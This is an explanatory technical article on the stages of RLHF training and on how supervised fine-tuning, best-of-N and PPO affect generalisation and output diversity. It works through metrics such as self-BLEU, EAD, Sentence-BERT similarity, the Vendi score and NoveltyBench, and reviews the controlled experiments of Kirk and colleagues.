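# Generalisation and output diversity across supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RLHF in large language models

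## What are the stages of RLHF training, and what do generalisation and diversity mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on web text makes the model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. Lambert (2025), in his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he still updates, shows the difference by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, fills in George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from the same base model, answers in two sentences.

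That further training is called post-training. Its classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good outputs, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Here, "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means the last stage, and "RLHF pipeline" means all three. Generalisation is how well the finished model performs on inputs unlike those in its training data, and output diversity is how much its outputs vary. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) connected the two in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, reporting that RLHF improved performance on unfamiliar inputs but made outputs much less varied.

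### One Reddit post through the pipeline

Much of the evidence comes from a summarisation dataset that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) prepared at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It holds 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary (a "TL;DR") by its author. In one post, a 20-year-old man wants advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, but it will be too cool to swim and he has no idea what to bring. His summary begins, "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified."

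Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of that summary. Write $x$ for the post, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the human summary and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gave to one token of the human summary, given the post and the summary's earlier tokens. The token "terrified" would add 0.69 to the loss if its probability were 0.5, and 4.6 if it were 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over all the posts. The loss doesn't include the post's own tokens.

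Stiennon and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this objective. It does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. The young man's own summary is unclear, because a reader could think he is dating someone he has been with for three years. Their SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote a clearer sentence about going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days ago, but left out that this was his first date.

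The reward model is an attempt to capture what people think is better. Labellers looked at pairs of summaries of the same post and picked one, which gave 64,832 comparisons. The researchers then took a fine-tuned language model, added a layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x, y)$, and trained it so that the preferred summary $y_w$ scores above the rejected one $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

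averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice in which the chance that someone prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a labeller picks a summary that mentions the first date over one that omits it. If the reward model scores them equally, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary leads by two points, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point afterwards at the average score of the human summaries. The labels themselves are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of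 the time.

Reinforcement learning now starts from the SFT model. The model writes its own summary of the beach post, the reward model scores the whole summary, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Researchers in this field call the language model a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs for a given input. In the account of Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, every token is an action, and the policy chooses it in light of the prompt and everything written so far. The objective is

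$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over posts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. In a toy example, the SFT model can write only two summaries of the beach post, one that mentions his nerves and one that does not, each half the time. If training shifts the odds to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With no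 shift it is zero, and if the policy drops one summary altogether it is ln 2, about 0.69. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the penalty for the move to 90/10 is 0.018. If the summary that mentions his nerves scores one point higher than the other, the same move raises the expected reward by 0.4. The penalty therefore does little to discourage the shift in this example, but its effect in general depends on $\beta$ and on how widely the rewards are spread.

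Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those on which the reward model had trained. When they optimised hard against an early version of the reward model, human ratings rose and then fell, until the model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model's summary of the beach post mentioned the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves, but it also ended with "Thanks!", which doesn't belong in a summary.

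These experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples outputs from the current policy and compares their rewards with those predicted by a second network, the value function. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. It also clips each update to limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

### Fixed data and the model's own samples

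In SFT, the target for the beach post is the same human summary on every pass. When the model trains on the fifth token, the four before it come from that summary. In use, the preceding tokens are the model's own, so if it opens with an odd phrase, it must continue from a text unlike any it trained on. RLHF does train on such texts, because it uses summaries the model wrote. Lambert describes SFT as a token-by-token update towards one specific response, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and adds negative feedback, which shows the model what to avoid. However, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally, because even an excellent summary can't be rewarded if it is never sampled.

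Researchers call training on fresh samples "online" or "on-policy", and training on a fixed dataset "offline". This distinction helps classify the other methods that recur in this literature.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is offline, meaning that its preference pairs stay fixed as the policy changes, though they may well have come from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model's score in the pairwise loss above with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Training then adjusts the policy directly, making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training.

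In best-of-N, the SFT model writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy receives no further training. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16 for summarisation. They included best-of-N because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effects of the two.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method like PPO but without a value function. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and scores each relative to the group, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some versions leave out the KL penalty, including the one *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses for mathematics with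 tools, so two "GRPO" results may differ in whether an explicit penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the approach, kept the KL-penalised objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical cases. Checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models both the correct answers they reject and the wrong ones they accept. The beach post has no such test, because many different summaries would be acceptable.

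Current recipes combine these pieces. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about ten thousand prompts, and leading models of 2026 go through many rounds. Few of today's models are therefore trained in exactly three stages, which matters when interpreting experiments that isolate one stage.

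### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

To measure generalisation, researchers need a score and at least two test sets. The usual score in these studies is a win rate, the share of cases in which a judge (often another language model) prefers the model's output to a reference answer. An in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training inputs, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different source. For models trained on Reddit summaries, Kirk and colleagues used held-out Reddit posts as the in-distribution set and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the OOD set. "Out of distribution" refers only to the fine-tuning data; the web text used for pretraining almost certainly included plenty of news.

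The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. A model with a smaller gap can still have a lower OOD score. Suppose model A wins 70% of the time on Reddit posts (in-distribution) and 50% on news (OOD), a gap of 20 points, while model B wins 40% and 35%, a gap of 5. B's score drops less when the inputs change, but A is still better at summarising news. Claims that one method "generalises better" may rest on either the gap or the OOD score.

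The gap also reflects differences between the test sets. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the shift from questions about engineering to questions about cooking. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering and 61.4% on cooking, a gap of −6.8 points. The model had not trained on the engineering set, so this gap cannot reflect how well it generalised from that set. The references can also differ in quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the dataset's reference summary. The gap is most useful for comparing methods on the same pair of test sets.

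### Two kinds of diversity

Per-input diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt, such as the beach post, differ from one another, averaged over many posts. Across-input diversity is how much outputs for different posts differ from one another, using one output per post.

A model can have across-input diversity without per-input diversity. For example, it might produce the same apt summary every time it sees a given post. Sixteen samples for one post would then be identical, so its per-input diversity would be zero, but its summaries of five hundred different posts would still differ because the posts do. If across-input diversity fell, the model would use the same stock phrases and tone whether a post was about a date or a broken boiler.

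Output diversity depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, every model gives one answer per prompt, however broad its underlying distribution. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature zero for their final human evaluations because it gave the highest quality. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at temperature 1.

The value of output diversity depends on the task. A novelist who asks for five openings wants them to differ. In red-teaming, where testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave, a generator that keeps returning to one attack will miss other weaknesses. Repeated sampling on a mathematics problem helps only if the attempts differ, since sixteen copies of a wrong answer are no more useful than one. GRPO also needs some variation, because a group of identical outputs with identical rewards leaves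 it nothing to compare. Kirk and colleagues consider reliability on new inputs important for a summarisation service and diversity much less so, but they think a chatbot needs both.

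## How is output diversity measured in summarisation and instruction following?

Every diversity score describes a set of outputs, so researchers first have to decide how to sample that set. Kirk and colleagues took 500 inputs from the test data and sampled 16 outputs for each at temperature 1. For the general case, take $N$ inputs and $K$ outputs per input, write $y_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th output sampled for input $i$, and let $D$ be any function that turns a set of texts into a number. The two kinds of diversity are then

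$$\text{PerInput} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}\}\big), \qquad \text{AcrossInput} = D\big(\{y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{N,1}\}\big).$$

For the Reddit posts, the first formula averages the scores of 500 sets of 16 summaries, one set per post. The second scores a single set of 500 summaries, one per post. Both results also depend on the choice of $D$, and the candidates measure different kinds of difference between texts.

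### Differences in wording

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a translation with a reference by counting the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that they share, and self-BLEU compares a model's outputs with one another in the same way:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j), \qquad \text{BLEU}(a,b) = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

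Here $p_n$ is the share of n-grams in text $a$ that also occur in text $b$, and BP is a penalty that applies when $a$ is shorter than $b$. High self-BLEU means low diversity. According to Kirk and colleagues, earlier studies used it to show that RLHF reduced diversity in particular settings. Self-BLEU detects repeated stock phrases well, but it can't recognise a paraphrase. "He's nervous about his first date" and "The poster feels anxious about going out with someone for the first time" share no two-word sequence, so their BLEU score is zero (or slightly higher in implementations that smooth it) and they count as completely different summaries.

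A simpler measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in the set by the total number of n-grams. This ratio is biased against long texts because they reuse more of their words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists met the same problem decades ago, when they applied the ratio to children's speech and it fell as a child said more.

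Their corrected version is expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words, $U$, by the number one would expect in a text of $C$ words if every word in a vocabulary of size $V$ were equally likely:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The probability that a particular word is absent from any one position is $(V-1)/V$, so the probability that it is absent from all $C$ positions is $((V-1)/V)^C$. The word therefore occurs at least once with probability $1-((V-1)/V)^C$, and multiplying this by $V$ gives the expected number of different words.

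Suppose the vocabulary has only 10 words. One model's outputs contain 10 words, 6 of them different, and another model's contain 20 words, 8 of them different. Plain distinct gives 0.60 and 0.40, which makes the second model look much more repetitive. EAD divides the number of different words by the number expected at that length, which is 6.51 for the first model and 8.78 for the second. The EAD scores are 0.92 and 0.91, so nearly all of the gap in plain distinct came from length.

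Real text uses some words, such as "the" and "of", far more than others, which the formula doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed stable as film subtitles and Reddit posts got longer, but fell for Twitter posts. The correction also does very little for small sets. With their suggested vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the formula gives an expected 476 different tokens for 16 summaries of 30 tokens each, which contain 480 in total, so EAD is almost identical to plain distinct. For 16 answers of 300 tokens, it gives 4,442 out of 4,800, but ordinary prose would contain far fewer. Liu and colleagues checked stability on sets of 2,000 sentences, so their result doesn't guarantee that per-input EAD is fair to models that write long answers. Kirk and colleagues average over n from 1 to 5, which should help, because longer sequences rarely recur by chance.

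Liu and colleagues also compared EAD with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. On everyday dialogues, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for plain distinct, but on film subtitles EAD's was only slightly higher, at 0.65 against 0.62. Ten systems is a small sample. The raters were also told that new words become harder to add as a sentence grows, which may have favoured EAD.

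### Differences in meaning

Sentence-BERT is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With $e_i$ as the embedding of output $i$, Sentence-BERT diversity is

$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

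The two paraphrases about nerves should now have similar embeddings. However, the similarity score depends on the network that produces the embeddings, and researchers use different networks, so a score of 0.3 in one study isn't comparable with 0.3 in another. Embeddings also depend heavily on topic. Every summary of the beach post concerns a young man, a girl and a trip to the beach, so a summary that mentions the first ever date may have nearly the same embedding as one that leaves it out.

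Natural language inference (NLI) captures something more specific. An NLI classifier reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst proposed a diversity measure based on such a classifier in 2022. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, define a version of it as

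$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders of the pair. If the classifier puts entailment at 0.95 and contradiction at 0.01 for two paraphrases, the pair scores 0.06. "He has never had a girlfriend" and "He had a girlfriend for three years" might get 0.02 and 0.90, for a score of 1.88. A pair of compatible facts, such as the cycling and the cold water, scores about 1.

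Contradictions between outputs raise NLI diversity. If two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one is usually wrong, so a model that invents facts can get a higher NLI diversity than a reliable one. On contested political or moral questions, contradictions may reflect a real range of opinion. Karouzos and colleagues found that one model gave contradictory answers to such questions, but could not determine whether these came from different stances or from incoherence.

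Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning can also move in opposite directions for the same model. During post-training of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, EAD rose on some tasks while Sentence-BERT diversity fell.

### The effective number of outputs

Averaging similarity over pairs of outputs can hide repetition. Suppose one model writes four summaries, two copies each of two texts with zero similarity to each other. Two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and the other four have similarity 0, so the average is one third. A second model writes four different summaries in which every pair has similarity one third. One minus the average similarity is 0.67 for both models, even though the first produced only two distinct texts.

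Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. They borrowed the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species in a habitat is four if four species are equally common, but close to one if a single species makes up nearly the whole population. For outputs, they arrange all the pairwise similarities in a $K \times K$ matrix $S$, with ones on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ of $S/K$. These add up to 1, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

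$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

For two outputs with similarity 0.8, the rows of $S/2$ are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of the eigenvalues is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325. The exponential of the entropy gives the score, so the two outputs count as about 1.38 distinct outputs. Two identical outputs would count as 1 and two completely dissimilar ones as 2. In the example with four summaries, the first model scores 2 and the second 3.46.

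Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because it kept producing clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. They also applied the score to image captions. Five human captions of the same image counted as 4.88 distinct captions on average, while five captions from beam search, which looks for a model's most probable outputs, counted as about three.

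The Vendi score does not measure quality, so random noise scores very well. It also depends on the similarity function. Karouzos and colleagues use Sentence-BERT similarities, so two different summaries count as one if their embeddings are indistinguishable. A follow-up paper, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), adds a parameter that makes the score more sensitive to either rare items or duplicates. It recommends the first setting for measuring diversity and the second for detecting repetition or memorised text.

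### Tests against human judgement

The main check on the older measures is an experiment in Tevet and Berant's (2020) *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to the same prompt, with content as different as possible. Each worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times, giving a second set with varied wording but the same meaning. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the first set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while every response in the second meant that little had happened.

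A measure of content diversity should score the varied sets higher. Tevet and Berant used 200 sets per task to compute the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set. They also had other crowdworkers rate the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

| | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT diversity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
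| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Sentence-BERT diversity clearly beat distinct-n, and on the Reddit replies it came close to the human raters. Distinct-n did better when Tevet and Berant used outputs from language models at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2 and correlated each measure with temperature. Its correlations were 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for Sentence-BERT diversity and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature affects the form of a text more than its content.

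Human ratings of diversity have problems too. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of responses when the responses were poor, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 per input.

Kirk and colleagues cite this work as evidence that all their metrics align well with human evaluations, but this overstates the results. The results support Sentence-BERT diversity reasonably well, but they offer little support for counting distinct n-grams as a measure of content, and they don't cover EAD or NLI diversity, which appeared in 2022. Tevet and Berant also deliberately left out summarisation because variety isn't necessarily desirable there. Using their results to defend a diversity score for Reddit summaries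 is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly mild one, since the summaries are also short.

### Why long answers are harder to score

The extrapolation is much riskier for instruction following, where an answer may be several paragraphs long. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models and suspected that the metrics were the reason.

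RLHF models tend to write longer outputs than SFT models, so whatever length bias remains in EAD could make an RLHF model look more repetitive than it is. Length also makes embeddings less informative, because a single vector has to represent the whole text. Two long answers might give the same background on laptops but recommend different ones. Their embeddings would be close even though the answers differ in the part the user asked for.

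NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from the outputs, while Karouzos and colleagues matched sentences by position, comparing first with first and second with second. Neither solution works well for long answers. Drawing a random sentence from each of two identical five-sentence answers gives the same sentence only one time in five. The other draws mostly pair unrelated statements, which makes the identical answers look different. When sentences are matched by position, an extra opening line in one answer ("Great question!") misaligns every later sentence.

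Instructions also vary in how many good answers they allow. Summaries of the beach post should all cover roughly the same few facts. In contrast, "List a capital city in Africa" has more than fifty correct answers, "Tell me a riddle" has no obvious limit, and a request for the boiling point of water at sea level has one. The average diversity score over 500 instructions depends on how many of each kind the test set contains, so a low score might mean that a model repeats itself or that most of the instructions have only one right answer.

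Output length can confound measures of diversity, but researchers can check for this. Karouzos and colleagues included summarisation partly because summaries have a bounded length, which limits the confound. They report that output length did not explain how their models ranked for diversity across 15 tasks.

### Counting the answers a user would want

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, which is a more practical criterion than a similarity score. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition. Five answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to the question "What's the best car to get in 2023?" were also equivalent, because they all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, though in different words. Eight people who answered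 the same question named eight different cars.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. To apply the criterion automatically, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They use it to compare each new output with a random member of every existing class, and put the output in the first class that matches or start a new class if none does. Distinct$_k$ is the number of classes among $k$ outputs. Existing measures such as BLEU agreed less well with the human labels than the classifier did.

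A high count is useless if the answers are bad, so a second score combines variety with quality:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of output $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the output starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set the patience $p$, the chance that the user asks for another output after each one, to 0.8. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the chance that the user reaches output $i$. Suppose a model gives three outputs, each of quality 8. The utility is 8 if all three differ, 5.4 if only the second repeats the first, and 3.3 if all three are equivalent.

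The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. With ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model produced 6.74 distinct answers on average, and GPT-4o produced 2.88. Yet GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81, because many of the small model's answers were poor.

NoveltyBench's criterion suits long answers better than n-grams do because it ignores differences in style, tone and length, but the classifier applies it imperfectly. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. One wrong judgement can create a spurious class or merge two real ones, so small differences between models may be unreliable. The quality scores come from a reward model, which may favour models trained towards similar preferences. Results also depend on $k$, the number of samples per prompt. *String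 Seed of Thought* (2025) uses the benchmark with eight samples, so its counts can't exceed 8 and aren't directly comparable with counts out of ten.

These newer scores have not replaced the older ones. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) still mainly use EAD, Sentence-BERT diversity, NLI diversity and the Vendi score, although they also measure diversity among only the correct answers.

### How temperature and top-p change a reading

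All these measures are computed on sampled outputs, which depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. If a token has probability $q$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $q^{1/T}$, so temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as are needed for their probabilities to add up to at least $p$. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for every model, although the developers of the base model recommend temperature 1.

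A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a summary can open in two ways and the rest is fixed. Model A produces the two openings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and model B with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. A simple measure of diversity is the probability that two samples from the same model differ.

| Sampling settings | Model A | Model B | B's shortfall relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
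| Temperature 1 | 32% | 9.5% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 16% | 1.5% | 91% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 16% | 0% | 100% |

Neither model changes from row to row. At temperature 0.6, model B's first opening has a probability of 0.99, which is enough to satisfy top-p 0.95, so the second opening is never sampled. Real outputs involve hundreds of such choices, and the same effect applies to each. Using the same settings for both models makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a claim such as "training removed 70% of the diversity" holds only for those settings.

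Raising the temperature has a drawback too, because it can make outputs less coherent as well as more varied. Tevet and Berant show five endings at each temperature for a story in which a man sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, four of the five were "It was a fire." At 1.1 the endings varied more, but one was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Most automatic measures would count that sentence as additional diversity.

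Models can also give more varied answers when asked for alternatives than when sampled independently. Zhang and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. On the 100 prompts they had written themselves, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of eight human writers this way, but none did when each answer came from a fresh conversation.

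## What did the first controlled comparison of the stages find?

Kirk and colleagues posted their study in October 2023 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2024. Companies had already deployed models trained with the full RLHF pipeline, but researchers knew little about what each stage contributed. Kirk and colleagues took the same pretrained model and compared three policies: the SFT model, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, and the SFT model further trained with PPO. In the abstract, they interpret their results as "a tradeoff in current LLM fine-tuning methods between generalisation and diversity". However, the clearest evidence for better generalisation comes from instruction following, while the evidence for lower diversity comes from summarisation.

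### The models, the test inputs and the judge

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained every model themselves, starting from LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in early 2023. They trained the SFT model for one pass over 116,722 Reddit posts and their authors' summaries. They then trained the SFT model further with PPO, using batches of 256 sampled summaries and a KL penalty with β = 0.05. PPO training had converged after about 250 batches, or 64,000 summaries. To save computation, they trained only the last 20% of the network's layers at each stage.

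They tried several learning rates for each type of model and chose the best using held-out Reddit posts, never news articles. If they had used news articles to choose, the articles would no longer have been a fair test of how the models generalise to unfamiliar inputs.

PPO started from the SFT model, so "RLHF versus SFT" here means SFT plus a further stage versus SFT alone. The further stage also drew on tens of thousands of human comparisons that the SFT model was not trained on. Best-of-16 used the same comparisons.

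For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models that Dubois and colleagues had released with AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for research on learning from feedback. These models were also based on LLaMA 7B. Their training instructions came from Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model is given a few example instructions and generates many more. Because the training procedure differed from the one for summarisation, a difference in results between the two tasks might come from the training rather than the task.

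Kirk and colleagues tested these models on held-out instructions from the same source and on two out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. The easier set, AlpacaEval, is a public benchmark that collects instructions from several sources. They created the harder set, Sequential Instructions, for this study by asking text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, for instructions with several steps, each related to the steps before it. One instruction is to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. Another is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain each choice. They shared the dataset on Hugging Face. It probably contains 533 instructions, based on the number shown beside it in a listing there.

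GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judged the outputs. For summaries, it received the post or article, the model's summary and the reference summary, and ranked the two summaries by how well they covered the important points without irrelevant details. Its instructions were to give the ranking that most people would give.

### RLHF scored higher, but its gap was smaller on only one test

RLHF beat SFT on all five test sets, both familiar and unfamiliar. Kirk and colleagues show most of the win rates only in bar charts, so the rankings are more reliable than any values read from the charts.

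| Shift from training to test | Ranking by win rate | Generalisation gap | Diversity of RLHF compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three | Much lower per input |
| AlpacaFarm instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three | No meaningful difference |
| AlpacaFarm instructions to Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF | No meaningful difference |

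All three policies did worse on news than on Reddit posts by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage over SFT didn't grow when the inputs changed. A developer who needed a news summariser and had only Reddit data would still choose RLHF over SFT, because it writes better summaries in general.

On AlpacaEval the gaps were again similar. Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with each other instead of with a reference answer. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were each about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution instructions. In their results section, they take this as a sign that both methods generalise better than SFT even on AlpacaEval. In their discussion, they are more cautious and describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. The cautious reading seems safer because the change is so small.

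RLHF had a clearly smaller generalisation gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, where the instructions had several steps and SFT's win rate fell much further than RLHF's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the distribution shift. If so, this might explain why RLHF models do so well as chatbots, since users make requests that the training data doesn't cover.

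This is a lot to conclude from one dataset, and the summarisation results don't fit it well. Kirk and colleagues describe the shift from Reddit to news as difficult too, yet RLHF had no advantage in the gap there. The kind of shift may matter more than its size. Output length is another possible explanation, because RLHF models tend to write longer answers. If a model stops after summarising the history of the Cold War, it has done only a third of what the user asked. Longer answers could therefore help on instructions with several parts, even if the model is no better at handling new inputs in general. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

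Kirk and colleagues mention two ideas from other researchers that might explain the advantage, but offer no theory of their own. The first comes from Xu and colleagues, who studied imitation learning in classical reinforcement learning. They found that an agent often generalises better if it also trains in situations it reaches by itself than if it only copies demonstrations. This loosely parallels the difference between RLHF and SFT.

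The second idea, from Yoav Goldberg, is that SFT may teach a model to state things it has no basis for. If a demonstration answers a question with a fact the model never learned in pretraining, SFT still raises the probability of that answer. RLHF trains on outputs sampled from the model itself, so it doesn't have to push the model as far beyond what it already represents. Kirk and colleagues did not test either idea.

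### The check with smaller models

LLaMA 7B is only one model at one size, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiments with OPT, an older family from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time they created the shifts within the Reddit data. They trained one set of models on posts shorter than 245 words and tested it on longer ones. They trained a second set on posts with more negative sentiment and tested it on more positive ones. They trained the third only on posts from r/relationships, the forum that supplies about 60% of the posts, and tested it on posts from all the other forums.

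At the largest size, the ranking matched the one for LLaMA both in and out of distribution, with best-of-N (N = 64) first, then RLHF, then SFT. RLHF's gap also shrank more clearly than SFT's as the models grew. However, SFT models did about as well on positive posts and posts from other forums as on the kind they had trained on, and only longer posts were noticeably harder.

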